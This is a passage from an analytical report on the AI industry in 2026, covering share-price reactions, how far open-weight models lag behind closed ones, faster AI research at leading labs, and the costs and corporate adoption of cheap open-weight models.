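Some software firms took longer to recover. In August, Salesforce's shares were still down about 20% for the year, although sales of its own AI agents had grown from $100 million to $1.5 billion a year within 18 months of their launch. The commentary *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques et al., 2026) argues that investors had misunderstood the company. AI agents need customer records, and Salesforce holds them.

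The rebound doesn't prove that the original fear was wrong, since share prices reflect forecasts whether they rise or fall. Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, argues that investors were early and looked first at the wrong companies. One person can easily switch to a new writing or spreadsheet tool, so AI is likely to take that business first. Large systems such as Salesforce's would lose business later, one task at a time. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test for software shares might come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

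Investors' preference between chip and software shares also kept changing. In early October chip shares were up 87.5% for the year, far ahead of software. By 26 November the two groups had performed about equally since January, according to هيربرت (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article in Arabic translation. Anyone who judged AI's effect on software by share prices would have reached opposite conclusions in April and October, although software customers' habits changed much less in between.

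### Games and 3D models in autumn 2026

Outside hacking, 3D modelling and video game development are the clearest candidate for a sudden change in late 2026. Willison noticed that the leading AI models had become very good at 3D modelling within about four months. They do this by writing code or by operating Blender, a free design program that had existed for years.

In August Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to make a game about a raccoon heist. It looked right but played very badly. A version from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was better but got dull after 90 seconds. In a talk that September, he reassured his audience that designing a *fun* game still took a human. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out on 22 September, to make a strategy game of his much more fun. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

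The two projects were different games, so this is far from a controlled test. A fair comparison would give Fable 5 the same instruction and the same 12 hours. Since September, Willison has also seen other people's AI-assisted games at two conferences and thought them worth playing, so it is less likely that he was just lucky.

If he is right, the cause was again mostly a better model. Attention and working practices have both changed, but only among a small group of people. Some independent game developers now work differently, and others are fighting over whether AI-assisted programming belongs in their field. A player who buys a few games a year would have had little reason to notice by November.

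### Releases that fell flat

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with the publicity that ChatGPT had lacked at its launch, and many people expected a leap like the one to GPT-4. Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that it seemed "just fine", better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Within days of the release, more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, the model GPT-5 replaced.

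Newport suspected that AI progress had slowed more generally. He attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to training bigger models on more text. Once that brought smaller gains, in his view, companies turned to refining existing models for particular tasks, which helped more on benchmarks than in everyday use. Marcus told Newport that he heard few companies describe the 2025 models as much more useful than the 2024 ones.

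Opus 4.5 came out three months after GPT-5, so it was a mistake to infer a plateau from one disappointing product. GPT-5 also gave a very large number of people better answers, because its automatic switch greatly increased the use of reasoning, but hardly anyone paid attention to that improvement.

OpenAI got a similar reception in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did better at complex professional work and cost much less per task, but developers who tried it early found it unreliable for programming and didn't want to give up Claude for it, according to 爱范儿's *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026). By early December the model was less than three weeks old, so many potential customers had hardly had time to try it.

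In spring 2026, some Chinese companies were selling AI services for much less than American companies charged, yet Second Thoughts found that they didn't seem to be winning much of the market. The essay's possible explanations include poor performance in real work, distrust of Chinese models and customers not having heard of them. A shortage of chips in China doesn't fully explain it, because companies elsewhere could run most of these models on their own servers.

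Khan Academy's AI tutor is a clearer example of a product that people rarely used, since pupils in the Tennessee trial seldom opened it. Before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff had about as much reason to expect that result as to expect ChatGPT to become popular.

### Attention, prices and work

The episodes differ a good deal in what moved and how long it took.

| Episode | Public attention | Share prices | Work done differently |
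|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A million users in five days | No sharp fall or rise tied to the launch | Few firms reported using AI a year later |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Peaked after a week | Nvidia down 17% in a day | Little sign of change |
| Coding agents | Mostly among programmers | Added to fears about software firms | Many programmers changed within about two months |
| Cowork plug-ins | Mostly among investors | Some firms down almost 20% in a day | No sign that many customers left their suppliers |
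| Games and 3D models | Mostly among game developers | No known effect | Some developers changed within weeks |
| GPT-5 | Widespread disappointment | Unclear | Far more use of reasoning |

Work changed quickly when individuals could decide to change it themselves, as programmers did with Claude Code, or when the change required no decision, as with GPT-5's automatic switch. None of these cases involved a large organisation rebuilding its work within a few months, the kind of change that would matter most to the economy.

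These cases also make sudden change after a new model look more common than it is, because people remember the releases that caused it. A fairer test would list all major releases and check what followed each one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) takes a similar approach, using 29 release dates from five American and Chinese developers. Around these dates, the shares most exposed to AI did better on average than the least exposed, so the crash after R1 was not a typical reaction.

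Even that list was partly chosen with hindsight. It includes R1 twice, for its release on 20 January and for the market's reaction on 27 January. Nobody would list the date a week after another model's release if nothing had happened then.

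## How far private models lead and open-weight models trail

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 unsettled investors because both looked nearly as good as the best American models. It is hard to say how close they were. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months. Nearly all of them are measured from when the closed model goes on sale, although its developer's staff may have had it for months by then.

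### From Anthropic's staff to a public download

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined benchmark score that puts old and new models on one scale. At least two open-weight models had reached Claude Fable 5's level by early December.

| What happened | Date in 2026 | Days since Anthropic's staff got access |
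|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 24 February | 0 |
| The public gets Fable 5, a model of the same class | 9 June | 105 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores above Fable 5 | 4 November | 253 |
| Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo, which scores about the same as Fable 5 | 1 December | 280 |

K3.1 Pro reached Fable 5's level 148 days after Fable 5's release and 253 days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, since Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models and a combined score hides a lot of detail. But the usual estimates leave out the fifteen weeks between staff access and Fable 5's release.

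### How to compute a lag

Raschka takes the day an open-weight model's weights come out and looks back to the first day on which the public could use a closed model with an equal or higher score. In symbols, the lag on day t is

L(t) = t − T(S)

where S is the best open-weight score available on that day and T(S) is the date on which a public closed model first reached it. K3.1 Pro's score of 337 matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. No better open-weight model appeared in the following weeks, so S stayed the same while t kept advancing, and by 3 December the lag was 93 days.

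Lags measured at release therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are on average. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days later. If no other open-weight model beat K3 in between, the lag grew to 195 days over that period, averaging 145, and then fell to 64 when K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

The lag also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader has moved. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, the best closed score rose to 368, but the lag didn't change, because K3.1 Pro still matched the same model from September. The lag will reflect Fable 5.2's lead only when an open-weight model reaches 368. Until then, any estimate of when people will be able to download a model as good as Fable 5.2 has to assume that open-weight models will take about as long to catch up as they did last time.

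### Estimates from two months to ten

Epoch AI put open-weight models' average lag on its Capabilities Index at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first five months of 2026, while the gap in scores grew from about 7 points to 8. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3 that includes both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Some of the uncertainty probably moves all the scores in the same direction, so comparisons between models are more reliable than this range suggests, but the extra month still doesn't mean much.

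Open-weight models lag most on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. In May 2026, they were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. These estimates are based on how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model passed each of a series of scores on a benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

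Lags in hacking ability fall in between. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

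AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model with the necessary hacking skill may also stall because it can't manage a long task. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". AISI also warns that the lag it measured can't be used to predict whether followers will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

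Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It bases the estimate on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla also estimates that closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so a closed model could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as an open-weight model of the same date (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the best open-weight model at that time would have had one of about 7 hours.

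Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up with private models in about 11 months. Mozilla calls the calculation simplified, so this projection is very uncertain.

| Test | Period or open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December |
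| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | May 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Hacking, AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Eight private benchmarks | May 2026 | 8 to 10 |

### Why the estimates differ

Training for public tests probably explains a good part of the spread. A developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or fail to remove its questions from the training data, and either will raise the model's score more than its general ability. Both are less likely when the questions are hidden. Few developers are likely to train for Epoch's test of understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind in September.

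Lambert, an AI researcher, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to appear right behind the leaders. But in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), he calls it naive to attribute their success to this focus, because their models are also strong in use.

Some of the extra lag on private benchmarks may not be real. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often test Chinese models on servers run by other companies, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have made closed models look better than they are.

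The choice of tasks can affect the measured gap even more. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 matched it 130 days later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, used different benchmarks, on which R1 was still well short of o1-preview in January 2025. An updated R1 caught up in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview after eleven months.

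Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails also vary. It beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, although its weights came out only 48 days after Fable 5. On Raschka's index, its lag is 95 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of products such as Claude Code.

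People also disagree about the lag because they use different dates. K3 was available through Moonshot's service on 16 July, and using that date gives a lag of 84 days instead of 95. A firm that only wants a cheaper service would use the earlier date, while one that has to run the model on its own machines would use the later one.

Lambert objects to measuring the gap with a single number because it hides which abilities open-weight models have matched. He says the industry changes its focus every 12 to 18 months. Developers first worked on chat, mathematics and simple code, then on complex programming and other agent tasks. By April 2026 the leaders were moving into fields such as accounting, law and health care, where there were few good tests. An average over existing benchmarks could therefore show open-weight models catching up just as closed models pull ahead on abilities those benchmarks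 don't cover.

This may also explain why people disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. It took about 20 months for GPT-3.5, counting from ChatGPT's launch, eight and a half months for o1-preview and just under five for Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues describe this as the time halving in each era. But there are only three eras, and the latest figure would be six months if GPT-5.2 were chosen as the first model of its era instead of Opus 4.5.

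Their description of a cycle is more convincing. A leading developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close most of the gap. An average lag measured early in the cycle will look worse for open-weight models than one measured late. Followers could therefore copy each new method faster than the last while their average lag hardly changes, because the leaders are also finding new methods more often.

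### What keeps followers close

Much of what makes models better is public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published methods and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. If the gains multiply, public methods and data together reduced the computing needed 44-fold. But their largest models used less than 1/500,000 of the computing that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5, so the proportions could be quite different for frontier models.

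Followers can train comparable models with less computing than the leaders. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5. Epoch's scores for the two models are within two points of each other, and its estimates imply that K2.5 took about an eleventh as many operations to train. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, however. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computing used for its Claude models have typically been too high. If the estimate for GPT-5 is also too high, the difference in training computing was smaller than Epoch's figures imply.

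Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*. This saves them some of the trial and error of finding out what a good answer looks like. Cloutier and colleagues think it helps ensure that no advance stays secret for long. But a developer can distil only what the stronger model will produce. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than expected from its other scores. This is plausible because the safeguards on closed models block many hacking requests.

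Lambert thinks distillation gets too much attention and the market for training environments, which are practice tasks that software can grade, gets too little. The leading American developers pay enormous sums for new environments and data, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He compares this to chip factories, where the first buyers of a new process bear most of its cost. He expects Chinese developers to keep up on any skill that someone can turn into a graded environment.

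He expects open-weight models to have more trouble with specialised office work. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, but accountants and lawyers keep most of their work private. The companies that sell closed models also have more business customers to learn from. Open-weight models are still weaker with long documents, too. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several items in a text of a million tokens. Lambert had to restart agents built on open-weight models more often than Claude Code or Codex.

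This lag is not unique to open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models of every kind have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. American developers of open-weight models have no obvious advantage either, since Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Developers that follow the leaders seem to trail by several months in any country, and publishing a model's weights afterwards does not make it less capable.

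### What developers keep to themselves

Developers seldom say when they finished training a model, but delays of months before release predate 2026. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, the wait for Fable 5 was 114 days.

Moonshot and Z.ai presumably also spend time testing models before they publish them. These delays have little effect on a comparison of release dates, because both the leading developer and the open-weight developer had one. They matter more to a hospital or bank that wants to know how much better the best existing model is than anything it can use. It would need to add the leader's private lead to the public lag.

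METR got a rare look at private models when a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

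The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when one includes other developers' models.

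Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. The report still includes a chart of model scores, which dprkay (2026) redrew in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of online comments. Two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public models and scored less than two points apart from them, a difference of about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent rate of 29 points a year.

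At that rate, the fifteen weeks between Mythos Preview reaching Anthropic's staff and Fable 5 reaching the public would amount to about eight points. Epoch estimated that public closed models were also eight points ahead of open-weight ones in spring 2026. The scales may differ slightly, but the private lead in this case seems to have been about as large as the gap most people were measuring.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was a little less alarming than the private one. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the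 difference is one of emphasis.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic had made it a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already met the threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

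METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and vague to show much. METR had good reason to distrust such surveys, because programmers in its first trial had misjudged their own speed.

The acceleration may also have a less dramatic explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same improvement a year later. The lower figure of 1.4 seems to fit this explanation, because including OpenAI's models makes the earlier period look faster. But METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, and found that the causes had changed during 2026.

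### OpenAI's training record

On 22 November, OpenAI published figures on *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers normally keep these figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained that publishing them gives competitors a clearer idea of where the company stands, but he thought it worth doing because developers need a shared measure if they are to agree on when to slow down.

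The measure is log-perplexity, the average surprise of a model at each token of a text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on for all N tokens. A lower score is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for this later model.

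Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. Starting from 0.76, models would reach that range in about five to six months at the new rate, compared with around three years at the old one.

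However, the old rate was unusually slow. From GPT-3.5 to early 2026, the fitted line falls by only about as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's products improved greatly in those years, but mostly for other reasons.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so that two years of ordinary research took effect at once. The company also had computing power that it hadn't been able to use well, which is a hardware overhang in the old sense. If this is right, the seven-fold rate will last only until OpenAI has caught up with itself. gw presents this as the explanation to beat, not as established fact.

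Predicting text is also only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own curve in reply, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the later training in which models learn to write code or solve scientific problems. He still considers the measure an excellent research tool.

Broader measures have shown no break like the one in OpenAI's figures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model could then be much better at predicting text but only a little better on benchmarks that allow plenty of time to reason.

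METR's chart also includes an internal OpenAI model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit. No public index has scores for internal models, so no estimate of the open-weight lag counts them.

### What faster progress would do to the lag

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, argues that faster research could compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lorica reports that METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing that long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the findings similarly, but adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that bottlenecks may still appear or the estimates may be wrong.

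Even a single doubling in the speed of closed models' progress could make a four-month lag represent a larger gap in ability. Suppose closed models have been gaining one unit of ability a month, with open-weight models four months behind. If closed models start gaining two units a month while open-weight models continue at one, the gap will grow from four units to eight over the next four months.

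| Months since the speed-up | Gap in ability | Measured lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 units | 4 |
| 4 | 8 units | 4 |
| 8 | 12 units | 6 |
| 12 | 16 units | 8 |

For the first four months of the speed-up, the measured lag stays the same although the gap in ability doubles, because open-weight models are still reaching levels that closed models passed before the speed-up began. A steady lag in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the gap in ability isn't growing.

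Followers would probably speed up too, since they could copy the new methods, train on better outputs and use AI in their own research. If they stayed four months behind, the gap in ability would still double to eight units and remain there. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average time between the leading American developers' releases also fell, from 213 days in the early years to 51 in the latest era. An open-weight model that is four months behind is now more than two releases behind, whereas a few years earlier it might have been level with the latest release.

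If developers keep stronger models private for longer, the measured lag may shrink. Suppose a company withholds its best model for six months and doesn't improve the models it sells in the meantime. If open-weight developers match everything on the market after four months, the measured lag is then zero, although the company's private model is still ahead and its staff may be using it to build the next one. Withholding the model would also make it harder for open-weight developers to catch up, because they couldn't train on its outputs.

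## How open-weight models change the speed of adoption

Once an open-weight model can do a job, any company with enough servers can sell access to it, and competition between sellers pushes the price down toward the cost of running the model. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones therefore limits how long a closed developer can charge extra for something new. By summer 2026, large American firms were using open-weight models, many of them Chinese, for everyday work. The low prices of open-weight models could spread AI faster, but could also give developers a reason to keep their best models to themselves.

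### What firms pay

*China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) compared the prices of a million output tokens, about 750,000 words. The table adds Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, at the price given in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Share of Fable 5's price |
|---|---|---|---|
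| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | 30% |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | $4.50 | 9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | $0.87 (July) | 2% |

K3 was two points behind Fable 5 on an Artificial Analysis index at the start of September, according to Mozilla. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. If K3 is the open-weight model in both comparisons, the leading closed model cost half as much as Fable 5, and customers could save a good deal without switching to an open-weight model.

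Open weights also don't fully explain the low prices, since Qwen4-Max is closed and costs about as much as GLM-5.2. Gordon mentions cheap electricity in China, cheap local chips and companies that will give up profit to win customers. But open weights protect customers if the developer raises its price. When DeepSeek made output 2.3 to 4.6 times as expensive on 16 August, its customers could move to another company that runs the same model, which Alibaba's customers can't do with Qwen4-Max.

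Firms usually save less by switching to open-weight models than token prices suggest, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that a code review at Uber cost at most $0.30 with an open-weight model, compared with $0.50 with the cheapest frontier model and $2.50 with the most expensive. After spending its annual AI budget in three months, Uber cut the cost of an average session by 52%, partly by using open-weight models and partly by reusing stored prompts and reducing how much the models reason.

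According to a passage Gergely quotes, AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by as much as 56%, with a 2% loss of quality, after it began using software that chooses a model for each request. Its programmers still used the most advanced models for complex work. Gergely cites the passage as evidence that AT&T cut its AI bill by 56%, but the figure is the maximum saving on those tasks.

Pinterest reported the largest saving. Its chief executive told investors that a transaction with an open-weight model costs less than 8% as much as one with a comparable closed model. He said the open-weight models also worked better, because Pinterest could train them further on its own data. Pinterest didn't publish the comparison, and executives have reason to emphasize savings to investors, but this is a plausible example of what companies can do when they are free to modify a model.

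Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Most are probably experiments. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, calls adoption "brutally concentrated", with only the most successful models getting any use. He also hears from companies that want small, specialised models for repetitive tasks and can't find good ones.

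### Free to download, costly to run

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and downloads as a 1.56-terabyte file, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, a common format, the file would be 5.6 terabytes, so the published version is already heavily compressed. Twenty Nvidia H100s have just enough memory to hold it, but these chips usually come eight to a server, so a company would need three servers. Those three servers would have about 0.36 terabytes left for the conversations and documents the model is working on.

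Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 24 of them cost about $630,000 a year. The same money would buy 42 billion output tokens from Moonshot at $15 per million, or 115 million a day. To match that, the company's servers would have to generate more than 1,300 tokens a second, day and night. The company would also have to pay engineers to keep the servers running, though it would avoid Moonshot's separate charge for input tokens.

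Most firms would do better to rent K3 from a company that can keep its servers busy with many customers, but they would have to send that company their data. A hospital that can't allow this could run a smaller model itself and accept worse results. Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one server ten index points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below.

Mozilla also surveyed developers with the research firm SlashData. More of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but open models reached production, meaning real use by staff or customers, 12 percentage points less often. When asked about difficulties, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security or legal compliance, 24% maintenance and only 17% the quality of the models. Mozilla concludes that poor tools, rather than weak models, cause the production gap. Mozilla campaigns for open software,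 so it has an interest in that conclusion, and model quality is still a common complaint. Even so, the answers suggest that better hosting could raise adoption without a better model.

Some obstacles to adoption may be misunderstandings. The researcher Frank Nagle, quoted by MIT Sloan, says firms wrongly fear that using an open model makes their private data public.

### Who uses them

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives, published an investigation into three companies that use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main details:

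| Company | What it does with Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs modified Qwen models on US servers; one summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | Has deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 in computing and running costs |
| Anysphere, the maker of Cursor | Built its own coding model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model |

Another Airbnb assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, so this is clearly more than experimentation. DoorDash's figure is less impressive than it looks, since 25 families at the minimum cost would total only $125,000. The chairs chose the three companies as illustrations, so their cases aren't evidence of how common such use is.

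The usual statistics miss companies' use of open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use wouldn't show up in payments to AI companies. Cursor's customers learned which model was inside Composer 2 only after an independent developer identified it. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) found that, for political reasons, many companies would rather not advertise their use of Chinese models.

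The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from many companies. Gordon reports that Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens used there by US firms in one week of July. In August, eight of the ten most used models by token count had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. DeepSeek had also overtaken Google, which had led in number of requests for 51 weeks.

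OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, and its data exclude usage by firms that buy directly from Anthropic or run their own models. Chinese models' share of tokens can also be much larger than their share of spending. If the Chinese tokens cost $4.40 per million, as GLM-5.2's output does, and all the others cost as much as Fable's, Chinese models would have 57% of the tokens but only about 10% of the spending. Many other closed models are cheaper than Fable, so the Chinese share of spending was probably higher.

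Downloads are an even rougher guide, because people may download a model many times or never use it. The chairs' report says Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Lambert calls download counts very noisy but finds that almost every other measure shows a similar trend, especially in comparisons of American and Chinese models.

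Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think the type of work done with open-weight models has also changed. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. They also report that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API in March. Use was growing fast over those five months, so Fireworks may not have been ahead in August. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, who pay for early news of such shifts.

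### How closed developers have responded

Closed developers have cut some prices and raised others. OpenAI reduced its prices within days of R1's release in January 2025. Gergely found that by September 2026 OpenAI's models were still getting cheaper, while Anthropic's were getting much more expensive. A typical agent run on Claude Opus 5 cost about 100 times as much as one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or a DeepSeek model. These models differ in capability, but the difference doesn't matter to a customer with a simple task.

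A shortage of computing power may explain why Anthropic could charge so much. A company that already sells all the computing power it has gains little by lowering its prices. Open-weight models probably lower the price of older AI capabilities more than that of the newest ones, which have no cheap substitute yet.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an AI investor who expects open models to handle 95% of companies' requests eventually, leaving 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. If each of those remaining requests cost 20 times as much as one handled by an open model, they would still account for slightly more than half of all spending.

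It is less clear whether this competition makes closed developers release models sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic released models more often in 2026, but Cloutier and colleagues treat this as part of the two companies' race with each other, which gave both good reason to hurry even without competition from Moonshot.

Competition could also have the opposite effect if developers keep models private to prevent copying. US agencies concluded in September that six leading Chinese developers had trained on answers from American models on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the chairs' report.

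Closed developers' known responses to copying have been milder than keeping models private. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes changes that Anthropic made in October. One stops users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. It had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability, so the decision isn't evidence that it feared copying.

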